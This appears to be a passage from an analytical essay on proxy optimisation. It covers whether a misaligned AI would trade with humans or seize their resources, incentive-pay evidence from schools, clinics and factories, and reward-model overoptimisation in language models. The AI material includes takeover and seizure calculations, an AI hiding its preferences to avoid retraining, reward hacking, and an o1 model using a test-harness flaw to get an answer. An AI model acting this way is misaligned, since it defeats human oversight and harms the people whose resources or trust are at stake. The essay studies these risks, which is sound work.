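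This result depends on how much the two sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But more exchanges alone aren't enough. If each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the value must fall by less than 0.06% with each exchange, which is possible if the exchanges are frequent or very valuable.

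The model also gives the attacker 5,000 once, while the traders keep earning forever. A real attacker could keep using what it had seized. If those resources brought in more than 3 in the time each exchange takes, the total gains from trade would never overtake those from attacking. The AI's choice therefore depends on whether people add more to the resources they hold than the AI could get from those resources by itself.

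Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, violence would have harmed everyone, so we can learn less from these studies about an optimiser that could win with little loss to itself.

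### What comparative advantage proves

The usual argument is that people would still have something to sell even if AI systems became better than them at every task, because they would have a *comparative advantage* in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less by doing them than the AI would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, then argues that it won't protect us. In his example, the country of Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns.

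| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with what it wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

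Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each spends making one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. If Sylvania trades hot dogs to Freedonia for two buns each, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than it would by making the hot dogs itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time.

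This reasoning compares trade with no trade, and Sylvania keeps everything it owns either way. Suppose instead that Freedonia can take Sylvania's kitchen. Each country has one kitchen, its output is limited by the hours available there, and Freedonia has spare cooks. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in its own kitchen, while seizing Sylvania's would give it at least 50 more hours. In those 50 hours, Freedonia's cooks could make 57 hot dogs and 57 buns, almost twice what the Sylvanians made there. Comparative advantage is still true, but it doesn't give Freedonia a reason to prefer trade to seizure.

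Yudkowsky makes the same point with horses. They could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. He also points out that Europeans didn't always gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. Native Americans were able to make agreements and signed many treaties, but they still lost most of their land.

Yudkowsky mainly argues against the claim that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, which he compares to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77 but probably won't. You could sell him a cookie for $77 only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could keep their sunlight through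 trade only if they used it to make something that the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with that light itself.

This is a good argument against relying on the size of the solar system. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would refuse to spare the light if it cared about people even a little, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He notes that human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is only a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Keeping us alive would take very little energy, but the optimiser would still need a reason to do it.

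### When the optimiser trades and when it takes

Suppose some people own land that is worth 10 to an optimiser if it trades with them and 12 if it seizes the land, before subtracting any losses from the seizure. If those losses are 3, seizing the land leaves the optimiser with only 9, so it trades. It seizes the land only if the losses are less than 2.

If trade is worth T to the optimiser, the land it could seize is worth S, and seizure costs c, the optimiser trades when T is greater than S − c. Comparative advantage shows only that trade can be worth more to the optimiser than leaving people alone, and gives no information about S or c.

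| Situation | Worth through trade | Worth if taken | Optimiser takes the land if seizure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 10 | 12 | less than 2 |
| People make a better offer | 11 | 12 | less than 1 |
| The optimiser finds a better use for the land | 10 | 20 | less than 10 |
| People do work that it can't replace | 14 | 12 | any amount (it never does) |

The optimiser may take the land even when this lowers the total value. Suppose that in the original case trade gives the optimiser 10 and the people 6, for a total of 16. If seizure costs 1, the optimiser ends up with 11 and the people with nothing. The total falls to 11, but the optimiser still prefers seizure because it gets more than it would from trade.

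People could respond by offering more. If they can live on 4, they can pay the optimiser 12, and it will trade as long as seizure costs anything. If they need 5, they can offer only 11, and they lose the land whenever seizure costs less than 1. Even a successful deal may leave people with little for things they value beyond survival, such as keeping a forest.

The optimiser also has to consider that seizure might fail. If failure would leave it with nothing and the attempt has no other downside, seizure is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 83%, because 83% of 12 is about 10. A defence that works one time in five would therefore be enough to protect the land in this case, but one that works one time in ten would not.

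The optimists can therefore be right about some optimisers and Yudkowsky about others, depending on what people can offer the optimiser, who enforces property rights, how damaging a conflict would be and whether the optimiser's wants have a limit.

### What people can offer

Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal earnings. Instead, she hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300. This leaves Alice $200 better off, even though she is twice as fast at taxes as Betty.

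Alice is short of time, but an AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of computer chips or energy. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live, and the chips that would have controlled repair robots can search for primes instead. If it is short of energy, people use up the energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

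They suggest that a more powerful AI might escape this energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the limit. But making more chips takes energy, materials and land. An AI that never has enough chips therefore has a reason to take the resources people live on, unless something else limits chip production. The chip shortage might protect people for a few years, but probably not for longer.

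People could also sell things they already own, such as computers, but Salib and Goldstein note that this works only until they have sold them. Renting them out would bring in money for longer, but only while the law protects the owners, because an owner who only collects rent contributes nothing that the optimiser would lose by taking the property.

### Who enforces property rights

Retired people can be rich and physically weak, yet nobody seizes the savings of retirees as a group. Optimists see this as a model for humanity's future alongside more powerful AI systems. AI systems might also support property rights out of self-interest, because newer systems will one day make each of them obsolete, and a norm of robbing the obsolete would then apply to them.

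The comparison is weaker than it looks, because retired people have the support of police, courts and younger relatives who are as capable as anyone who might rob them. An AI system that could stop anyone from building its successor would also have no reason to fear becoming obsolete. The argument works best if there are many AI systems, none can defeat the others, and each expects to need the law's protection. Even then, they could agree to protect one another's property but not ours.

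Salib and Goldstein want to attach duties to the rights they propose. AI systems would have to disclose how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. Once an AI owns property and can earn more, it has something to lose, so fines and bans can deter it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, because the copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them.

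These duties are meant to address a danger that the rights create. An AI that has to trade now might use its earnings to become strong enough to attack later. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because, in their model, an AI without rights would attack anyway. If people could instead contain the AI or delay building it, giving it rights might make them less safe.

### The cost of conflict

Salib and Goldstein think that rights matter mainly for AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without them, and a system that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself would have little reason to respect them. They argue that such a system would have to be extremely powerful, because it would need to win before people could damage anything it wanted.

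People could make seizure less rewarding by preparing to destroy those things. Salib and Goldstein suggest, among other things, a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, since this would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people. In the land example, destroying a quarter of the land's value would reduce what the optimiser gets from seizing it from 12 to 9, so the optimiser would trade. But the optimiser must believe that the mechanism will work and that it can't disable the mechanism first.

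Even a very strong AI may gain from a deal if a fight could destroy what both sides want. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over the world and a 10% chance of destroying everything in the attempt. Otherwise, people stop it and keep everything. On average, the attempt gives the AI 20% of the world's resources and people 70%. Both would do better with a deal that gave the AI 25% and people 75%. Better safety measures also reduce the share people need to offer. If they cut the AI's chance of success to 5%, it should accept anything above 5%.

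Suppose the AI would have a 99.9% chance of success in a fight and a 0.1% chance of destroying everything. It would still gain by leaving people 0.05% of all resources if this removed the need to fight. Even 0.05% of the Sun's light is about a million times as much as reaches Earth. If people asked only for Earth's sunlight, the AI would gain from the deal unless the risk of destroying everything in a fight was below about one in two billion.

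This seems to answer Yudkowsky, but it assumes that peace is completely safe for the AI. People who survive might later build a rival system or break the agreement. If that risk is greater than the risk of fighting now, the AI has a reason to attack even if it doesn't want the sunlight.

### Institutions for making deals

Most misaligned systems would probably share some of our goals, or at least want things that we could easily provide. For example, a chatbot that liked swearing might agree to report its own lapses with customers if its developers let it write a rude blog for people who chose to read it, which would benefit both sides. But at present, a system that admitted to such a preference could expect its developers to retrain it, so its best strategy might be to hide what it wants.

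The general obstacles to bargaining, private information and broken promises, are especially serious here. An AI that revealed its plans in order to get a better deal would help people defeat those plans, and people who revealed their defences would help the AI get around them. One possible solution is for each side to appoint a delegate to negotiate in a sealed system that publishes only the result and then erases the delegates' memories. Even the result might reveal something, since a generous offer suggests that the side making it is in a weak position.

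The AI would also need to know that an offer was real and not a test meant to expose it. Developers could publish a policy against fake offers and keep to it for years. Both sides could also place what they had promised with a third party. If the AI's preferences were unclear or unstable, a trust could hold what it was owed until someone worked out what would benefit it.

Deals with AI systems would still have two problems. A company can promise its own money or computers, but not a share of the world's resources on behalf of everyone else. And if people pay AI systems not to cause harm, a system may gain by inventing threats, so developers would have to reward useful work or honest disclosure without making misalignment profitable.

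### Whether the optimiser's wants have a limit

If the optimiser in the land example wants only 10 units in total, trade gives it everything it wants. Taking the land would add nothing, so it would trade as long as seizure had any downside. Like the robot with a satisfiable proxy, it would have no reason to protect people or to take more from them.

Yudkowsky thinks that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks that training for this produces persistence. He compares such systems to Stockfish, a chess program whose general search for winning positions leads it to fight for every pawn. One could build a version that gives pawns away when it is sure to win, but it would be no simpler.

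He also mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that had to break into a program as a security test. When the program failed to start, the model used a flaw in the testing system to start it and obtained the answer. This shows persistence, but the task had a definite end, and a system can work very hard to find one answer without seeking unlimited resources.

Yudkowsky also argues, without relying on this example, that even an AI with modest wants might build a more ambitious system to satisfy them, because that could take the AI the least effort. And if an AI has many different wants, only one of them has to be unlimited for it to keep using more energy. These arguments suggest that modest wants are an unreliable protection, though they don't prove that no one could design an AI whose wants stay modest.

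An optimiser might also always want more but value each extra unit less. This doesn't change its choice if seizure is certain to succeed and the resources used come out of what it gains. If seizure uses up 1 unit, the optimiser still prefers the 11 units it would end up with to the 10 it would otherwise have. Risk makes it more cautious. Suppose the value of a holding is the square root of its size, and failure would leave the optimiser with nothing. It would then need a 91% chance of success to give up a certain 10 for a possible 12, rather than the 83% it would need if it valued every unit equally. That extra caution protects people only while they have some real chance of stopping the seizure.

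## Evidence from targets and incentive pay

People who work for a bonus are much weaker optimisers than the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and most of them care about more than the bonus. But researchers can observe what happens when a bonus rewards one result and not others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that the unrewarded results suffer if the tasks are substitutes and improve if they are complements. Studies of teachers, doctors and factory workers have found both gains and losses in unrewarded results.

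### Unpaid subjects that improved

In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) report an experiment in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. They randomly chose 100 schools where each teacher could earn an individual bonus, 100 where all teachers in a school received the same bonus, and 100 for comparison. The bonus depended on how much pupils' average maths and language scores rose. It averaged about 3% of a year's salary.

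After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths than pupils in the comparison schools, and 0.17 higher in language. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The average of these gains, 0.22, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

Pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, even though teachers earned no bonus for these subjects and so might have been expected to neglect them.

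The progress in maths and language seems to explain these gains. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for it, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to the other two subjects. Progress in language generally mattered more than progress in maths, perhaps because a child who reads better can learn more from any textbook.

Teachers apparently did nothing extra for science, whereas the workshop owner provided rest because it raised output. A teacher who could have raised maths scores by dropping science lessons would still have had a reason to drop them. There is weak evidence that some did, as second-year pupils in bonus schools scored about 0.05 standard deviations lower in science than their maths and language scores predicted, though this may be chance.

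The schools also had a lot of slack. According to a national survey that Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite, a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and less than half were teaching. The bonus didn't improve attendance. But 42% of teachers in the bonus schools said they had set extra homework, compared with 20% in the other schools, and 16% said they had taught outside school hours, compared with 5%. Observers who sat in on lessons saw no difference, so this evidence relies on teachers' own reports.

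Muralidharan and Sundararaman also cite the economist Derek Neal's argument that incentive pay is more likely to help where people would otherwise do little. Suppose an hour of good teaching produces one unit of learning, and an hour of exam drill produces half a unit but raises scores more. A teacher who teaches well for two hours a day produces two units. If a bonus makes this teacher drill for five hours instead, learning rises to 2.5 units, even though the good teaching has stopped. For a teacher who already taught well for five hours, switching to six hours of drill would reduce learning from five units to three.

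In Andhra Pradesh, the gains don't seem to have come only from drill. Some test questions took an unfamiliar form to check whether pupils understood the material. Pupils in bonus schools improved about as much on these as on standard textbook questions.

### Exam scores that rose alone

*Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2012) describes an experiment in 100 schools in rural Kenya that had a less encouraging result. A random half of the schools took part in a programme that rewarded teachers for pupils' exam scores.

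*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) found that scores rose on the exams that counted towards the reward but not on unrelated exams. It also found that teachers' attendance and the amount of homework stayed the same, while exam preparation sessions became more common. J-PAL, a research centre that tests anti-poverty policies, reports that schools in the programme became 4.2 percentage points more likely to hold such sessions in the first year and 7.4 points more likely in the second.

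Pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. *Teacher Incentives* takes this as a sign that they had learned strategies for answering multiple-choice questions.

The reward formula also gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam, to discourage dropping out. More pupils took the exam, but the dropout rate didn't change.

Pupils lost their advantage after the programme ended. Glewwe and colleagues consider this consistent with teachers having focused on short-run scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman caution that the effects of almost all educational programmes fade once the programmes stop, so the fading doesn't prove that pupils had learned nothing. The unrelated exams are stronger evidence, because real learning should have raised scores on those too.

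Still, the Kenyan result was a lack of improvement on other exams, not a decline. It looks most like the case in Thomas's model where the proxy's error is independent of true utility, so that optimizing the proxy harder stops helping but does no harm.

The contrast with India may partly reflect how much Indian schooling centres on exams. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that in such a system, good teaching may not differ much from teaching that raises scores. They didn't test what happens after the bonuses stop, so the Indian gains might have faded too.

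### Unpaid care that fell behind

In 2004, the United Kingdom began paying family doctors for meeting targets, such as recording the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. Up to 25% of their income depended on this scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), studied the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in England. They compared 23 activities that the scheme rewarded with 19 that it didn't. The scheme started everywhere at once, leaving no control group, so they projected the trends from 2000–1 to 2002–3 forward and measured how far the later results departed from them.

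In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities were significantly ahead of their trends, by as much as 38 percentage points. The largest gains were mostly in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy. Unrewarded activities as a group stayed close to their trends.

By the third year, only 14 of the rewarded activities were still ahead of their predicted levels, and the unrewarded ones had fallen behind. Unrewarded measurements, such as blood tests, were 5.6% below the predicted level overall, and seven of the nine were significantly below it. Results for unrewarded prescribing were more mixed, with four of the ten activities significantly below trend and one above.

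Care can improve and still fall behind its earlier trend. One unrewarded activity was measuring the cholesterol of patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. In 2000–1, 16.3% of these patients had a recent measurement. By 2006–7, 53.7% did, compared with the 63.8% projected from the earlier trend. Whether these patients gained or lost depends on whether the baseline is the 2000–1 rate or the projected one.

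The second comparison is accurate only if the improvement would have continued at the same pace until 2007. Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and found only small errors, but they couldn't check the projection to 2007. The improvement came from other efforts to raise the quality of care, which might have slowed down anyway.

If the shortfall was real, competition for doctors' time and attention is a plausible cause. Practices earned money for measuring cholesterol in patients with heart disease or diabetes, but not in patients with only peripheral arterial disease. During consultations, the practices' computers also displayed reminders about rewarded activities.

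Most practices passed the highest thresholds for most rewarded activities in the first year, after which further improvement earned them nothing. Unrewarded care fell behind after this point, whereas a robot with a satisfiable proxy could have stopped once it reached its target. One possible reason is that practices had to keep meeting their targets, because many records counted only if they were less than 15 months old.

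*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and combined the numbers from 11 of them. The table gives the median departure from the earlier trend, in percentage points.

| Type of activity | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Newly rewarded | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 |
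| No longer rewarded | −10.7 | −12.8 |

All the review's figures for activities that were never rewarded come from the study by Doran and colleagues, so the review doesn't independently confirm their finding. It does suggest that by the third year the scheme had produced little improvement in the rewarded activities either.

The drop after payments ended may be partly because doctors still gave the care but stopped recording it. Other evidence suggests that the records did not match the care given. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered fell no faster than expected from a comparison with other countries, although related hospital admissions did fall, possibly for other reasons.

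Ho and colleagues also found that some unrewarded care improved. When doctors were paid to record risk factors or give advice on smoking for some patients, they sometimes did so more often for patients they were not paid for. Once a practice has set up a routine, it may be easier to apply it to everyone. But patients surveyed after the scheme began reported slightly less continuity of care, which was not one of the 19 activities.

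The scheme could also steer doctors toward the less useful of the activities it rewarded. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* found no association between the size of a payment and how much the activity was likely to improve health. This is the problem of wrong weights that Cross and colleagues studied.

### Faster work with more defects

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied a result that the employer couldn't see. They worked with five firms in Fujian, China, that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The firms inspected products lightly and couldn't tell who had made a faulty one. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every unit and record who had made it.

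The experiment covered 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations. In some periods, workers could earn a bonus of roughly 40% of their base pay for producing more. Output was 16.2% higher in these periods than in the control periods, and the defect rate was 72.4% higher.

The averages combine two groups with very different results. Workers normally paid a fixed hourly wage increased output by 29.0%, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate (a payment for each unit) increased output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant loss of quality only among fixed-wage workers.

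Whether such a bonus is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful defects are. Suppose a worker with a fixed wage makes 100 units, one of them faulty. With the bonus, the worker would make 129 units, about 2.5 of them faulty, so the number of sound units would rise from 99 to about 126.5. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm would benefit unless each extra faulty unit cancelled the value of more than about 18 sound ones.

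If ten of the original 100 units were faulty, the bonus would produce about 14 more sound units and 15 more faulty ones. The firm would then be worse off even if each faulty unit did only as much harm as a sound one did good. The same percentage changes can therefore bring a large gain for a small sacrifice of quality, or a net loss, depending on how many units were faulty to begin with.

### Why the results differ

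| Case | Reward | Rewarded result | Unrewarded result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian teachers | about 3% of salary | maths +0.27 and language +0.17 standard deviations | science +0.11 and social studies +0.18 standard deviations | two years |
| Kenyan teachers | reward for exam scores | higher scores on linked exams | no gain on unrelated exams | two years |
| British doctors | up to 25% of income | 14 of 23 activities ahead of trend | measurements 5.6% below trend | three years |
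| Chinese workers with a fixed wage | about 40% of base pay | output +29.0% | defect rate +97.0% | about 18 observations per worker |
| Chinese workers with a piece rate | about 40% of base pay | output +3.7% | no significant change in defects | about 18 observations per worker |

We need separate evidence of how the tasks are related to explain these findings with the multitask model. If we call the tasks complements wherever the unpaid result improved and substitutes wherever it got worse, the model can fit all of the findings, but the reasoning is circular. Inventing a hidden drawback whenever someone passes up a gain is circular in the same way.

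In the Indian study, pupils' progress in maths and language accounts for their progress in the other subjects. Before seeing any results from the Chinese factories, we could have expected speed and care to compete, because checking each unit takes time. The British case is less clear, because different unrewarded activities moved in different directions.

The Indian schools had plenty of slack, and the subjects without incentive pay improved. The Chinese workers on a fixed wage also had room to produce more, yet surprisingly, quality fell among them but not among the piece-rate workers. Hong and colleagues suggest that the fixed-wage workers started far from their personal production frontiers, while the piece-rate workers were already close to theirs.

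Spare capacity therefore didn't protect quality. An efficient robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense would have used up the spare capacity before lowering quality. The workers had little reason to do this, because staying as careful while working faster is more tiring and didn't increase the bonus.

Piece rates may still harm quality. The model that Hong and colleagues use predicts that workers on a piece rate already put less effort into quality before any bonus is introduced, so a small further change may mean only that most of the loss has already happened. The two groups also worked in different factories and were not randomly assigned to their normal form of pay, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the contrast.

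The cases in the table differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reward size, so they can't establish that small rewards are harmless and large ones damaging. Within the Chinese experiment, similar bonuses had very different effects on the two groups. Muralidharan and Sundararaman do warn, however, that too large a bonus makes unwanted distortions more likely.

The Indian experiment allows a better comparison of stronger and weaker incentives. A shared bonus usually gives each teacher a weaker incentive than an individual one, because colleagues receive part of the reward for that teacher's effort. After two years, the average gain in maths and language was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with shared ones. Individual bonuses also did at least as well in subjects that didn't count towards the bonus, although the differences weren't always statistically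 significant. A stronger incentive can be better for both rewarded and unrewarded outcomes when improving the first helps the second.

A reward may also be too weak or poorly designed to change anything. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay for teachers had no effect on learning. If people don't respond to a reward, we learn nothing about what they would give up for it.

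### What someone could still see

Researchers cannot tell whether science lessons suffered without testing science. The results in these studies were unrewarded but measurable, and the people being studied may have known they could be measured. In Andhra Pradesh, teachers heard about the extra tests a week beforehand in the first year and expected them in the second. British doctors kept records of unrewarded care that others could later examine.

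People may protect a result they aren't paid for if their employer can see it. Hong and colleagues think this helps explain why most earlier studies found little or no loss of quality. In an earlier experiment at one of the factories they studied, two members of the team rewarded quantity in tasks where managers could see the quality, and quality didn't suffer.

In one experiment, an economics journal paid referees to submit reports by a deadline. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, remained as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

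The secret inspections in China come closest to testing a result that workers believed was unmeasured. Even there, the inspectors could look only for defects they knew how to recognise. If an incentive damages something nobody has thought to measure, no study of this kind will detect it, so the published evidence probably understates such losses. It may also miss benefits for the same reason.

Attention alone can also change behaviour. In the Chinese factories, an encouraging letter with no money attached raised output by 9%. To control for this effect, Muralidharan and Sundararaman visited and tested the comparison schools in the same way as the bonus schools, so that only the bonus differed.

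### Short trials and final states

None of these studies found a final state like the one in Theorem 1. Teachers still taught science, doctors still treated patients who earned them no bonus, and the Chinese workers presumably still made mostly working clocks. People get tired, take pride in their work and have limited time to find new ways to raise a score, so the fact that they still produced unpaid results doesn't refute the theorem.

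The studies are more useful for testing its premise that giving up an unmeasured feature always makes room for more of the measured ones. The extra defects in China suggest that taking less care did allow faster work, at least among workers with a fixed wage. The Indian results are harder to interpret, because learning rose in both science and maths, and we can't tell whether fewer science lessons would have raised maths scores further.

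More time could change the results in either direction. Workers may discover more ways to raise the measured result at the expense of other results, but an employer who notices the damage can change the target, which the robot's designer can't do in Theorem 1. In the British scheme, unrewarded care fell short on average only after the first year, so a one-year study would have found large gains in the rewarded activities and no overall harm to the rest.

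## Evidence from AI training

AI developers also train their systems on partial measures, and training can search far more widely for ways to raise a score than a teacher or factory worker who wants a bonus. Language models are a good example. They write one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, according to learned probabilities. Developers want answers that people like, but people can't judge every answer during training. Developers therefore collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, which is a proxy for human judgement.

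The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. The model in training (the *policy*) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also deducts more from the score the further the policy moves from the *reference policy*, an unchanged copy of the original model. In a simpler method, *best-of-n*, the model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

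*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n, it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000.

### A score that rises and then falls

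Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and called its score the *gold* score. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and used these labels to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

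The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at zero, these formulas describe the gold score R well:

- For best-of-n, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, the standard method above, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how fast the score improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Since KL divergence is d squared, the whole gain is gone when KL reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

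Larger reward models and more data improved gold scores and made them fall less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Results with newer models and methods

Later work found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

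In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the peak about 12% less than going from 1,000 to 10,000, although it takes ten times as many new comparisons. The exact formula is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to the data fits badly.

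Aouad and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit on the gain, which depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The drift that developers allow should therefore increase with the amount of data, but only slowly. The researchers selected among answers that a fixed model had written, so they have not shown that the same law holds when training changes the model.

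In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit users' votes, provided the gold rating.

Between its peak and the end of training, the gold rating fell by an average of 60 Elo points with the judges that answered immediately and 130 with the judges that reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a 60-point lead means winning about 59% of comparisons, and a 130-point lead about 68%. Part of the fall may be due to chance, because the highest of several dozen noisy ratings is probably an overestimate.

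The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight settings the policies they trained had lower peak ratings. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. A reward model's accuracy on familiar text is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when a policy optimises against it.

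The gold judge is itself a proxy, and it agreed with the Reddit votes only 79% of the time. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the difference.

### Errors can produce the same curve

The rise and fall resemble the path from (2, 2) in the happiness-and-beauty picture, where true utility rises until the slack runs out. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and they compare it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case of a proxy that leaves out relevant features.

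But errors in the score can produce the same curve even when no features compete. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a quality of 3, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. As in Thomas's model, the score is the quality plus an independent error, and we keep only the answers that score above some threshold.

The table compares two kinds of error. In the *heavy-tailed* case, the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1, and no error is below 1. In the *light-tailed* case, the chance is e^−x, which shrinks much faster as x grows.

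| Score needed | Average quality with heavy-tailed error | Average quality with light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| above 4 | 2.82 | 2.86 |
| above 10 | 2.01 | 2.86 |
| above 30 | 1.66 | 2.86 |
| above 100 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

To score above 100, a bad answer needs an error above 100 and a good answer needs one above 97. If the errors have heavy tails, these two events are almost equally likely, so quality hardly affects which answers we keep. If the errors have light tails, the good answer is still about 20 times as likely to pass as the bad one, however high the threshold.

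The heavy-tailed column rises and falls like the curves in the experiments, but good answers never become harder to produce, and average quality never falls below the original 1.50.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of both results. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, strong selection returns average utility to its starting level. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence and no more utility than the reference policy. If the error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit.

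Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause utility to fall, so Kwa and colleagues think that error and utility were probably dependent in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They add that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails, or that a more thorough search might find extreme scores in the public models.

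*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides further evidence of dependence. It reports that a language model's gold score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when the model was trained against a small reward model with no limit on its drift. Independent error alone couldn't have lowered the score so far below its starting point.

Even so, dependence doesn't require competition for resources. Optimising hard against a learned reward can eventually make a language model write nonsense. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, so a policy that follows mistaken scores far from ordinary text will probably produce it, even if a sensible answer would have scored just as highly. In Theorem 1, by contrast, beauty disappears because giving it up makes room for more happiness.

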